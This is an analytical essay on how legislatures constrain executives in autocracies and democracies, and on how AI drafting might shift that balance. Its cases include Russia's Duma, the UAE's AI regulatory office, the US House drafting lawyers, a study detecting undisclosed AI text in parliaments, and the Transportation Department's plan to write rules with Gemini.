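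Evidence that these legislatures constrain rulers is mixed. Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth asked whether they make foreign investors safer from expropriation (seizure by the government). Few of the investors surveyed thought so, and more believed that a legislature raised the policy risk to their projects. Political risk insurers' ratings of expropriation risk were also unrelated to whether the legislature contained several parties. Countries with multiparty legislatures did, however, have stronger legal protection for minority shareholders against company insiders. Jensen and colleagues conclude that members bargain over rules for private business that help the economy grow, while the ruler keeps his power.

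Their result counts against the view that legislatures restrain dictators in general. It is less of a problem for Boix and Svolik, whose theory doesn't predict that a legislature will protect people who can't stage a coup, such as foreign investors. The shareholder rules are also the sort of law a government could now draft with AI, by adapting other countries' company codes. It would still have to get the insiders who lose by such a code to comply, and a forum in which they had a say in its terms may help with that.

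### Finding out what people think

Dictators have trouble learning what their subjects want, because people who fear punishment keep their complaints to themselves. Mistakes can lead to unrest. Williamson and Magaloni mention relatively minor tax increases in Jordan that set off major protests. Legislators can bring grievances from their districts, and legislative elections can show the ruling party which local politicians are popular.

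Vietnam's National Assembly supplies another kind of information. Its deputies question ministers in public hearings. Paul Schuler, whose study Williamson and Magaloni summarise, found that these hearings tend to target ministries that the Communist Party does not control directly, which are probably the ones its leaders find hardest to monitor. Officials whose misconduct comes out may lose their jobs. Subjects that the party manages closely generally stay off the agenda. Schuler also found that public interest in a topic, measured with Google Trends search data, influenced what the deputies took up.

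AI could most plausibly replace the legislature as a source of information about the public. If a scholar can follow the Vietnamese public's concerns through search data, so can the Vietnamese government, and a capable model could combine that data with hotline complaints, court filings, prices and hospital records. It could do this every day, while many authoritarian legislatures meet for only part of the year. People may also be more honest in their searches than when they talk to officials.

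AI's advantage over a legislature shrinks where people know that the state is watching. A model trained on what frightened people say in public will predict what they will say in public, and the ruler may mistake that for support. Ministries can also falsify the records they feed into the system. They can mislead deputies too, but a deputy can call a factory manager or walk through a market to check. A televised hearing protects the leadership by letting the public watch a minister take the blame for a failure, which a private forecast cannot do.

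### Settling quarrels inside the executive

The most detailed evidence that these legislatures affect what laws contain comes from Russia, where the political scientist Ben Noble did two years of fieldwork. Few Russians thought the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had much independent power. Noble's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'* (2015), quotes a sitting deputy, Valerii Gartung, as saying that the legislature "stamps decisions taken by the executive branch". If the Duma did only that, government bills would pass unchanged.

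Noble began by comparing countries, as he describes in The Conversation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had collected data on how budget bills passed through legislatures in 33 states without free and fair elections. About three-quarters of those that supplied data reported that spending figures had changed during passage, some upwards and some downwards. The governments reported this themselves, and their answers don't show who was behind the changes.

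Noble collected every bill that Russia's president or government submitted and that became law between 2008 and 2013. After he removed types of bill that he couldn't fairly compare, he had 837. He used two measures to compare the text of each bill as submitted with the final law. One is the change in the number of words. The other, "unique word frequency difference", is based on how often particular words occur in the two versions, so it can detect changes that leave the length the same. Both measure changes in wording rather than policy, so an amendment that raised a tax rate from 13% to 30% would barely register.

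Amendment was normal, and some bills changed beyond recognition. Bill 293332-6 entered the Duma in June 2013 as a two-page text on the state registration of aircraft. The Duma adopted it that October as a 65-page document on complicated points of tax law.

Noble found evidence that such changes came from disputes within the executive, although most explanations would credit the deputies with some independence. The evidence came from a statistical analysis of what predicted larger changes and from interviews and documents used to trace particular bills. Ministers who had lost an argument in cabinet, or who had never heard about a proposal, continued the fight in the Duma through amendments. Sometimes the government was in a hurry and submitted a bill before ministries had finished negotiating. In other cases officials had kept a rival ministry out of the discussion, and it learned of the bill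 only when the Duma published it. Deputies then ratified whatever settlement the ministries reached.

Noble (2020) argues in *Authoritarian Amendments* that factions within the executive use legislative procedure to learn what they don't know about one another and to check that colleagues keep to collective decisions. In one of his cases, the Russian government had rejected a change to how the state prosecutes tax crimes, but President Putin sent the bill to the Duma anyway. Ministers could then see that he backed it. They delayed it and obtained amendments before it became law.

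China offers a parallel. Xiaobo Lü, Mingxing Liu and Feiyue Li studied education proposals in the National People's Congress and its advisory sister body. According to Williamson and Magaloni, they concluded that government agencies recruit deputies as proxies, who form a coalition and submit the agency's proposal as their own. A large coalition shows the party leadership how strongly parts of the state feel about the issue.

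This is bargaining, although voters play no part in it. Each ministry has expertise, staff and allies that the others need, and the procedure lets each see a proposal and demand changes. Noble warns against reading amended or failed bills as signs that democracy is coming. But the ministries do limit one another, and sometimes the president, which an undivided executive would not do.

An AI system that held every ministry's drafts could detect on the first day that a proposal on aircraft affected the tax code, months before anyone noticed in the Duma. The tax ministry would benefit only if the warning reached it. An operator in the president's office could just as easily use the system to find out which ministries would object and keep the draft from them until the vote. Detecting a conflict also doesn't settle it. The finance and economic development ministries, which Noble describes as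 disagreeing over revenue from natural resources, understood each other's positions but wanted different things.

The speed of lawmaking matters more in Russia than the vote count suggests. The aircraft bill spent about four months in the Duma. If the government cut that time by 70%, a ministry that first learned of the bill when it was published would have roughly five weeks to read it, find a friendly deputy, and negotiate.

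### Do these legislatures matter at all?

All of these explanations could be wrong for the same reason. Strong allies may force a ruler both to keep a legislature and to share power, in which case the legislature is only a sign of their strength. Thomas Pepinsky has pressed this objection hardest. His review of three prominent books on ruling parties, *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013), draws on two bodies of theory that treat authoritarian institutions as "epiphenomenal", meaning by-products of deeper political, social or economic relations.

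Pepinsky's doubts come partly from fieldwork in Southeast Asia. A colleague once asked him for good research on how legislatures affected policy in Malaysia, or in Indonesia under Suharto, and he replied that there wasn't any, because legislatures didn't make policy there. In *Institutions, Authoritarianism, and Field Research*, Pepinsky (2012) wrote that knowing a dictatorship has a legislature does little to help predict whether it will murder its subjects, favour one ethnic group, or answer protests with concessions or force. In a later essay, *Authoritarianism* (2014), he adds that the same institution will do very different things in different regimes. He still wants scholars to compare institutions, since only comparison can show that a country's supposed peculiarities are incidental, but he wants them to explain first what the conflict in each regime is about.

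China's recent history supports him. In the decades of reform before Xi Jinping, committees of the National People's Congress initiated some legislation and held substantive hearings. That activity has largely disappeared, according to *The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The congress still exists, but it lost influence as the balance of power around it changed.

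Under Ahmed Sékou Touré, Guinea had a constitution, a ruling party and National Assembly elections in 1963, 1968, 1974 and 1980. Soldiers took power within days of his death in 1984, dissolved the assembly and the party, and abolished the constitution.

Defenders of the institutional view can accept much of this. In the example of the ally and the ruler, a coup was worth 20 with or without a legislature, so the balance of power was the same in both cases. The only difference was whether the ally could see the accounts, and that was enough to decide between an honest bargain and a coup driven by suspicion. An institution can therefore matter even though it has no force of its own. Boix and Svolik's account already includes the other half of Pepinsky's point, because their legislature stops working when the allies lose the means to rebel.

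Institutions can also shift the balance, but Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that they constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. This access strengthens potential challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over power and resources. In the example, giving the ally a powerful ministry might raise the value of rebellion from 5 to 20, while a seat in an assembly with no staff or budget probably wouldn't. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) regard the study of institutions as fundamental to understanding authoritarian regimes, but they pay as much attention to who runs the defence ministry as to whether a parliament exists.

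Venezuela offers evidence both for and against the idea that legislatures constrain authoritarian rulers. After the opposition won the National Assembly, it tried in 2016 to remove President Nicolás Maduro through a referendum. Wilson and Woldense describe how he responded by shutting the assembly out and seeking a new constitution that would let him bypass it permanently. He probably wouldn't have done this if the assembly were irrelevant, but he did succeed in bypassing it. A hybrid regime's legislature is most dangerous to the ruler when his opponents might win it, and that is when he would most want another way to make law.

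Statistical studies haven't settled whether legislatures stabilise autocracies. The abstract of *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) describes support for the idea as limited and attributes this to a lack of direct measurements. Counting legislatures doesn't help much because nearly every regime has one. *The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset* estimates how much real influence each had over policy and state resources, for 6,814 country-years between 1946 and 2023. Better measurement will help, but it won't remove the problem of cause and effect, since a ruler who feels secure can risk weakening his legislature and may also last longer.

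If Pepinsky is right, a ruler who replaced his legislature with an AI system would change little, because he would still have to satisfy the same people. They would bargain elsewhere, perhaps in the cabinet or over dinner. The serious danger would be AI that let him stop needing them. On Boix and Svolik's view, closing the legislature also poses a smaller danger even if he still needs his allies, because they would lose sight of what he is doing and both he and they would be more likely to miscalculate.

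### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the obvious test case for these ideas because its government has announced a standing role for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its General Secretariat. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said the AI system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, track the effects of laws on people and the economy, and regularly suggest changes.

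The 70% speed-up was a target announced at the launch, before the system had produced anything that could be timed. Sanders and Schneier's objection that drafting is seldom the bottleneck applies here, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a federal law takes ten months, with three for research and drafting and seven for consulting ministries and the separate emirates. Eliminating research and drafting time would save only 30%. To save 70%, the government would also have to cut consultation from seven months to three. So if the Emirates reaches its target, either drafting used to take most of the time or officials are now consulting people less, and only the second would weaken bargaining.

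The country's nearest thing to a parliament, the 40-member Federal National Council, could do little about it. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members, and an electoral college selected by the rulers elects the other half. The cabinet sends bills to the National Council, which can debate them, propose amendments, or vote against them. If the president or the Federal Supreme Council, which consists of the seven rulers, objects to the National Council's decision, they can return the bill. If the National Council doesn't change its position, the president can issue the law with the Supreme Council's approval. When the National Council isn't in session, the cabinet can obtain a law without it and inform it later.

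The AI office therefore doesn't remove a veto, since the council never had one, but it may compete with the council as a source of information. Citizens make up only around a tenth of the population, and foreign residents have no say in choosing council members, so the cabinet could use data on how a law affects foreign residents to learn things the council is badly placed to know. However, council members can embarrass a minister by complaining in public about a law's effects, while the data can do so only if the cabinet publishes it.

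The Emirati system does have real vetoes in the Supreme Council, where substantive decisions need five of the seven votes, including both Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's. Each ruler also controls his own emirate's government and natural resources, so the rulers are allies with something to withhold, as Boix and Svolik's theory requires. A drafting system wouldn't change the voting rule, but it might change what the rulers know about one another. An office that maps local laws alongside federal ones will see where an emirate's rules would obstruct a federal plan. A ruler who can consult the same map can prepare his objections before the proposal reaches him, instead of first learning of it when the cabinet's draft arrives.

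## Does AI drafting strengthen legislatures against executives?

Legislators can use the same models as the Emirati cabinet, and some people expect them to gain more from doing so. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue this in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They write mainly about the United States and predict that AI will reduce the executive's power to make policy.

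Their argument starts with how detailed a law is. If a law tells an agency to limit "harmful" emissions, the agency decides what counts as harmful, whereas a law that lists the chemicals, limits and deadlines leaves those decisions with Congress. Legislators who distrust the president therefore want detailed laws, and they distrust him more often than they used to. Government was divided, with one party holding the presidency and the other controlling at least one chamber, in only 7 of the 34 Congresses up to 1970, but in 20 of the next 28. Congress also passes so few bills that each one has to cover demands that have built up over years. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

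Detailed laws take a lot of work, and most legislatures don't have the staff for it. Lobbyists fill the gap with free research and drafting that serve their clients' interests. Sanders and Schneier think AI could do this work instead. One model can write about subjects as different as crop-harvesting subsidies and energy standards for street lights, and it can keep track of thousands of pages. They suggest that a single AI tool might do as much for an office as several extra staff, at far lower cost. Legislatures could start using it without changing their rules.

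Suppose the 0-to-100 scale from the earlier bargaining example now measures how strictly an agency regulates a pollutant. The current rules are at 20, the deciding member wants 50, and the president, who runs the agency and can veto the bill, wants 30. A one-line law telling the agency to act would produce 30. A law that set the limits itself could produce 40, the most the president would sign. The detailed law brings the result 10 points closer to what the member wants, but she'll write it only if that gain is worth the work. AI reduces the work, so some laws that would have been vague become precise. She still can't get 50, because the president would veto it.

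### What the studies measured

Sanders and Schneier cite a finding that significant laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. The figure comes from Shaffer's *Power in Text* (2020), which covers almost all federal laws enacted from 1993 to 2014. Shaffer trained a neural network to find the official bodies named in each law, such as departments, inspectors general and congressional committees. He counted two bodies as linked if they appeared in the same section, and defined a law's complexity as the average number of links per body. A law that names three bodies in one section has a complexity of 2, while a law that names each of them in a separate section has a complexity of zero.

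Complexity in this sense depends on how many bodies share responsibility, not on how precisely the law instructs them. A law that ordered one agency to enforce 500 exact limits could score zero. Shared responsibility still restricts the executive. Shaffer's main example is a 2009 law on aid to Pakistan, which gave the State and Defense Departments joint authority over one of its funds. Making two departments agree adds something like a veto player inside the executive. It also gives outside groups more chances to intervene or sue, so some of the power the president loses may go to them instead of to Congress.

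The 65% is a raw difference in averages and applies only to the 18% of laws mentioned in the CQ Almanac's yearly summary of Congress. The difference was still over 50% after Shaffer controlled for policy area, sponsor and other factors. He found no clear difference among the remaining laws. He argues that elaborate arrangements take research and consultation, so legislators make the effort only on issues their constituents notice.

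This missing effect may be the best evidence for Sanders and Schneier's argument. If the effort of writing complex laws puts members off, AI should make everyday laws passed under divided government more complex too. If members don't much care how agencies carry out everyday laws, AI will change little. Shaffer's method is largely automatic, so researchers could apply it to laws enacted since chatbots arrived to find out which is true.

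Sanders and Schneier also point out that legislatures with fewer resources borrow more of their text. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, found this pattern in nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between American states from 1982 to 2014. Using a plagiarism-detection method that compares word frequencies, they scored each state's law from 0 to 100 for similarity to the closest earlier one. Indiana's 2000 law on leaving newborn babies safely in official care scored 71 against the Texas law of 1999. A bill from California, which has the most professional legislature, would score about 21 points lower than one from New Hampshire, which has the least professional. On a different index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. Low spending on staff seemed the most likely cause, but that result was no longer statistically significant when they relaxed their assumptions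 about the data.

Copied bills can also contain errors. Governor Jay Nixon of Missouri vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes its model laws to state legislators. House lawyers now complain of the same mistake in AI drafts. For a part-time legislator without staff, the relevant comparison is between an AI draft and a copied bill, because she was never going to get one written from scratch by an expert.

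### Capacity and executive orders

Presidents can also act without a new law by issuing executive orders, which instruct agencies using powers that the president already has or claims to have. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, Bolton and Thrower (2015) argue that whether presidents issue more orders when Congress is hostile depends on legislative capacity, because a capable Congress can punish a president who bypasses it. They examined every non-ceremonial order from 1905 to 2013. According to their summary for LSE (2015), presidents issued 55% more orders a year under divided government before 1945, when Congress had much less capacity, and 10% fewer after 1945.

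The Second World War and the growth of the federal government also separate these periods, so the comparison would be weak evidence on its own. But Bolton and Thrower found that the effect of divided government depended on how many staff Congress had and how much was spent on it. With Michael Barber, they later studied more than 24,000 orders by state governors. Thrower said in Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019) that governors' restraint "depends on the legislature's capacity to retaliate".

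*Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism* covers presidential directives from 1946 to 2020 and reports that presidents facing divided government are more likely to use memoranda and other less visible instruments. Some of the restraint in issuing executive orders that Bolton and Thrower measured may therefore be a switch to documents that Congress is less likely to notice. AI could help Congress find these documents, since a model can read every memorandum and compare it with existing law.

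According to the Hoover Institution's description, Bolton and Thrower's *Checks in the Balance* defines a legislature's capacity as its resources combined with its policymaking powers. AI adds resources, but a legislature without the power to amend rules, cut budgets or demand documents will still lack it. This limits how well the argument applies outside the United States. The British government writes most of the bills that Parliament passes, so a more detailed statute there may only record more of the government's own decisions.

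### The lawyers who check the drafts

The US House is the best place to test whether AI adds capacity in practice. Its Office of Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in 2023–24. Each of its 68 attorneys therefore averaged about 380 documents a year, or three every two working days.

The office has since grown to 78 attorneys, but 58% of them have less than ten years' experience there, according to The Next Web. Hiring more attorneys doesn't help quickly. Burke (2025), who heads the office, told appropriators in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that there is a "training bottleneck" because the experts who must train new attorneys in a subject are also the ones with the backlog in it.

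Much of this workload predates AI. House members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015–16 and 9,709 in 2021–22, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of the second period. In the first 60 days of the Congress that began in 2025, the office received 72% more requests than in the same period two years earlier. AI may explain some of this increase, but a new president had also just begun his term, and his party controlled both chambers.

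The complaint that AI drafts take longer to fix than to write comes from one adviser to the office, though Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with it. The history in TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) makes the complaint plausible. Ward Hussey was the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members and specialist staff first agreed on the policy in ordinary language, and Hussey questioned the staff closely about its consequences and the alternatives before he and his colleague John Buckley turned it into a statute. The House tax committee gave this up in the mid-1990s, when it began to require legislative text before its drafting sessions.

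A staffer with a chatbot can skip Hussey's questions. The lawyer who receives the draft then has to work out which choices the member made and which the model made, as with the negligence exception in Porto Alegre. That usually means talking to the staffer, and it takes longer when the text already looks finished. Better models will probably stop confusing tax credits with deductions, but they can't identify what a member wants if the member hasn't decided.

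A model could also ask the questions. TaxProf Blog suggests that lawmakers could recover some of Hussey's method by going back and forth with AI instead of using it as the only step between an idea and a bill. A staffer who had answered twenty good questions before writing any text would save the lawyers a lot of time. Persuading busy offices to work this way would be harder, because they can get a complete bill in seconds.

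By April 2025 the office had made legal review easier to avoid by setting up a "formatting only" track for people who bring their own text and don't want a lawyer to assess it. Burke's reasons are sensible, since the track frees experts for requests that need them. But members can now introduce a bill written by a chatbot, or by a lobbyist using one, that looks like any other bill even though no House lawyer has checked whether it works.

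### Undisclosed AI text

Nobody knows how much AI text reaches parliaments, because the people who use it rarely say so. In June 2026, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues estimated the amount for Britain and Sweden in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. For each country they took 1,400 texts written before chatbots were available. A Gemini model summarised each one, and then a model wrote a full text from the summary alone, much as a busy politician might ask it to. A GPT model wrote half of the British texts, and Gemini wrote the rest.

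Suvanto and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell the human texts from the AI ones. It gives each word and pair of words a weight, adds up the weights, and labels the text as AI if the total is zero or more. On individual paragraphs it hadn't seen, it was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish. They ran it on 4,209 British written statements and 13,565 Swedish motions, which are proposals from members of parliament. The earliest texts predate ChatGPT, so the share flagged among them shows roughly how often the classifier mistakes human writing for AI.

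| Texts | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in the latest period |
|---|---|---|
| British written statements, whole text | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (January–April 2026) |
| British written statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, whole text | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for the names of AI tools and related words, and found no text that disclosed AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union asks parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version, but its guidelines aren't binding.

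The increase in detected AI use is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because members who thoroughly rewrite a chatbot's text may escape detection, while people who have picked up a chatbot's style could be flagged. The British figure for whole texts rose from 0.2% in 2025 to 2.1% in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only four months. British written statements come from ministers, so the British half of the study is mostly evidence of the executive using AI.

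The Swedish figures are more informative about legislators, who also seem to be writing more. Suvanto and colleagues downloaded about 4,300 motions per session for the period before mid-2021 and about 5,700 per session for the period since. These averages don't show when the rise began, so it may have little to do with AI.

### Turning text into votes

More text gives members more power only if other people have to respond to it. In the House, the Rules Committee, which the majority party's leaders control, usually decides which amendments to a major bill can come to a vote. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 defence bill, and the House agreed to 338. AI could raise the number filed to 10,000, but the number that get a vote would still depend on the leaders and the time available. Choosing 338 amendments from 10,000 would give the leaders more influence than choosing them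 from 1,387.

Colleagues also learn less from an amendment that took no effort. A member who spent a week drafting one showed that she cared about it, which helped anyone who might want to trade for her vote. A party leader can't tell from reading an amendment whether it took a week or a minute. Suvanto and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised AI text about as often as they would by guessing.

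AI drafting helps legislators most where a lack of expertise had kept them out of the bargaining. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. With such tools, an office without a budget specialist could offer a serious alternative to a committee's figures, which matters in any chamber whose rules allow a vote on that alternative.

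The gain also depends on whose ideas legislators use the tool to express. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that offices will give up their own power to party leaders or powerful interest groups if they mainly use AI to write down those groups' positions. They prefer a member who uses a trustworthy tool under her exclusive control to one who relies on a corporation's lobbyists. They write that 20% of American state legislative staff reported using AI by the end of 2024 and another 40% were considering it. These figures don't show whose positions the staff were writing up.

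### Lobbyists and microlegislation

Lobbyists can use the same models, and they usually know what they want. Garrett and Jansa reported in a 2015 LSE article that, on the two issues they studied, state legislators tended to base their bills on interest groups' model legislation rather than other states' laws. AI makes part-time legislators less dependent on these groups because they can ask a model for a draft. But it also lets a group write a differently worded bill for each of the 50 states, so software that looks for copied text wouldn't reveal the common source. According to Gizmodo, one House staffer told Politico that people and organisations outside Congress are a big part of the AI drafting problem.

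Lobbyists could also use AI to write microlegislation, the easily missed loopholes that Amy McKay describes. McKay studied amendments to the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act and traced some to lobbyists' requests.

A bill could charge every medical device company a $10 million fee but exempt "firms founded before 1987 with fewer than 600 employees". If only one company fits this description, it saves $10 million. Nobody else loses enough to complain, and few readers would notice, because the wording doesn't name the company. Writing such a clause takes a lobbyist time and skill, but AI could search a whole bill for the smallest change that would help a client most, and do this for every client. A few words can have large effects. In 2015, a four-word drafting mistake in the Affordable Care Act put health coverage for more than 7 million people at risk.

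Legislators could also use AI to find these clauses. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, told The Economist (2026) that she uses AI to fact-check lobbyists during committee hearings and has "caught lobbyists in lies". The lobbyist's task is easier because he knows which phrase matters, while the member has to check them all. To spot the exemption in the example, the member's model would also need data on companies' founding dates and sizes. But the lobbyist already had expert help, whereas few members could read a 1,484-page bill in the days before a vote, which a model can do in minutes. Members would benefit most if they had the final text early enough to act on what the model found, but party leaders usually control when they get it.

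### Overseeing agencies

Legislatures also have to check whether agencies follow the law, and AI may help more with this than with drafting. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agency decisions have become too complicated for Congress, the courts and the public to examine properly. One of Caputo's examples is the recent revision of the federal air-quality standard for fine particles, in which the agency took three years to change one number, handled 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. No congressional office could go through that record by hand. A model could read it and identify the assumptions behind the number and the objections the agency never answered.

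Some congressional staff already use AI for simpler parts of the job. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a subcommittee used it to suggest hearing witnesses and help write questions for them. Oversight requires less agreement than legislation. A single member can publish an embarrassing discovery about an agency, but she needs a majority in both chambers to change the agency's powers.

Making documents easier to read doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Caputo treats the ability to understand a decision as only a precondition for holding officials accountable. Members of the president's party often have little reason to embarrass him, so when his party controls Congress, AI may find many problems that the majority doesn't want to investigate. Members of the minority usually can't force an agency to release documents. Sanders and Schneier accept that Congress often has good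 political reasons to stay vague and leave hard decisions to others. Bolton and Thrower's results suggest the same limit, because congressional capacity restrained presidents whom Congress opposed.

Complaints from outside groups can get legislators interested in what an agency is doing. Political scientists call these complaints "fire alarms", and they save legislators from having to monitor the agency constantly. Companies, charities and journalists could use AI to read agency records they once had to ignore, and so raise the alarm more often. Legislators with little interest in particle pollution may become interested when a hospital in their district complains about it.

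Agencies also use AI, and reported more than 3,600 uses in the federal government's latest inventory. An agency that can produce a 200-page explanation of a decision in an afternoon can produce many more of them, and the explanation may reveal little about how officials reached the decision. Caputo therefore proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system used in their decisions, recording its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, so that overseers can check the explanation against the file.

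## Can executives use AI to make more law under delegated powers?

Agencies can write rules under an existing statute without another vote in Congress, so faster drafting should help them more than it helps legislators. In the US, an agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule that responds to them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out this process, called rulemaking, and lets people harmed by a rule challenge it in court. AI can shorten the writing but not the comment period. By December 2026, the Trump administration had announced much more rulemaking with AI than it had visibly done.

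### Why legislatures delegate, and how they keep control

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, describe delegation as a choice between two flawed ways of making policy. Congressional committees trade favours, while agencies may pursue their own aims. Congress therefore delegates the subjects it handles worst, such as trade and military base closures. As a warning against Congress writing the details itself, they cite the Smoot–Hawley Tariff of 1930, whose many exact figures came largely from the protected industries. A detailed statute therefore doesn't guarantee that legislators control policy, whether people or AI draft it.

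The danger of delegation is that an agency can move policy away from what the legislature agreed. Suppose a pollutant has no limit, which is 0 on a 0-to-100 scale of strictness. The House wants 60, the Senate 50 and the president 30, and they pass a law meant to produce 45. The agency then sets a limit at 30. Both chambers would like to restore 45, but the president would veto the bill, and they rarely have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. An agency that preferred 10 would also choose 30, because all three would agree to reverse any weaker limit.

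Legislators can limit executive lawmaking under delegated powers in advance by writing narrow mandates. John Huber and Charles Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) uses the length of statutes to measure how tightly legislators bind agencies. It finds that legislatures wrote longer laws when they disagreed with the executive and had the capacity to write them. Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* finds support for a related prediction, that Congress leaves the executive less discretion when different parties control the two branches.

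Congress can also control agencies through the procedures it requires them to follow. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that notice and comment stops an agency from surprising Congress with a finished rule. Affected groups learn what is coming, the agency has to build a record of evidence, and legislators have time to step in. Procedures can also favour the groups that Congress wants to help, which political scientists call stacking the deck. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested this idea on a reform of doctors' fees in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Comments seem to have given influence to people with something to lose, regardless of what Congress intended.

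Complaints from affected groups, the "fire alarms" of the previous section, are the form of control that takes legislators the least effort. If they work perfectly, agencies do what legislators want and nobody needs to complain. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that there would also be no complaints if Congress had no control at all. A fall in the number of hearings or reprimands after agencies adopt AI would therefore be hard to interpret.

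### What happens if the legislature does nothing

British ministers can make law through statutory instruments, which Parliament hardly ever rejects. Some Acts also give ministers "Henry VIII" powers, which let them amend or repeal Acts of Parliament by statutory instrument. In some other countries, presidents can issue decrees that immediately override statutes.

| Instrument | What it can change | If the legislature does nothing |
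|---|---|---|
| US federal rule | Details within a statute | The rule takes effect |
| British statutory instrument | Details within an Act | Most take effect; some need an approval vote |
| British instrument under a Henry VIII power | Acts of Parliament | It usually fails, because most need an approval vote |
| Argentine decree of necessity and urgency | Most statutes, immediately | The decree stays in force |
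| Brazilian provisional measure | Many statutes, immediately | The measure lapses after about four months |

Faster drafting helps a government most where its decrees stay in force unless the legislature rejects them. A Brazilian president who issued three times as many provisional measures would need Congress to find time to approve them all. In Argentina, a decree stands unless both houses reject it, so a busy or divided Congress would be enough. In December 2023 President Javier Milei issued a decree of 366 articles that changed or repealed dozens of laws. The Senate rejected it the following March, but it stayed in force because the lower house did not. The economist Federico Sturzenegger and a team of lawyers had prepared much of the text during the election campaign, for a rival candidate. A government with a capable AI model could do more of that drafting after taking office.

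In 2022 the British government introduced a bill under which thousands of laws inherited from the European Union would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved them. Departments had to go through the laws to find out which ones mattered, and officials ran short of time. In May 2023 the government abandoned the automatic expiry and proposed a list of about 600 laws to repeal. AI might have made the original plan look manageable, although ministers would still have needed to decide what to keep.

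### How slow drafting protects people

Suppose agencies issue 1,000 rules a year, and congressional staff, journalists, companies and charities can together closely examine 100 of them, or 10%. If AI triples the number of rules to 3,000 and these groups can still examine only 100, the share falls to about 3%.

That drop in the share of rules that get close review could also change which rules an agency tries to make. Suppose the agency gains 1 from a rule that stretches the statute if nobody reviews it closely, and loses 12 through court defeats and hostile hearings if somebody does. Trying the rule loses the agency 0.3 on average when 10% of rules get close review, but gains it about 0.6 when only 3% do.

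Real reviewers don't pick rules at random, and people complain most about the rules that hurt them most. Reviewers can also use AI, and if it triples their capacity, coverage returns to 10%. But after finding a flaw, a trade association or charity must still gather evidence, hire lawyers and interest a member of Congress, often within a comment period of 30 or 60 days. A narrow mandate depends less on time, because a statutory ceiling of 40 applies to the 3,000th rule as much as to the first, though somebody still has to notice when a rule exceeds it.

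Slow rulemaking does harm too, and many lawyers think the process is far too slow. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee examine the long-standing complaint that procedural requirements have overburdened rulemaking, using data on the number and speed of federal rules from 1950 to 1990. Other counts suggest that these requirements may not be holding agencies back much, since many have kept using notice and comment heavily. If so, AI has a smaller backlog to clear than its supporters hope. But people can die when a safety rule takes five years instead of two, and reviewers can't do anything about a good rule that an agency never finishes.

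### The Transportation Department's plan

The most ambitious American plan comes from the Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, cars, railways and gas pipelines. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staffers, that the department intended to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini. It aimed to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major rules before agencies publish them. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes.

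Zerzan told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. "We're flooding the zone." He also said President Trump was very excited about the initiative, and he called the department the "point of the spear" in a wider federal effort.

At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. He took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staffer recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. Another remembered him dismissing most of what goes into the preamble, where an agency gives its reasons, as "word salad". But judges look mainly at those reasons when they decide whether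 a rule is lawful.

The department also has fewer experienced staff to check the drafts or object to them. It had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the first year of Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". He had left the previous August, before the plan existed. His complaint will weaken as models improve, but even a more reliable model will lack information about how the department wants to weigh safety against cost.

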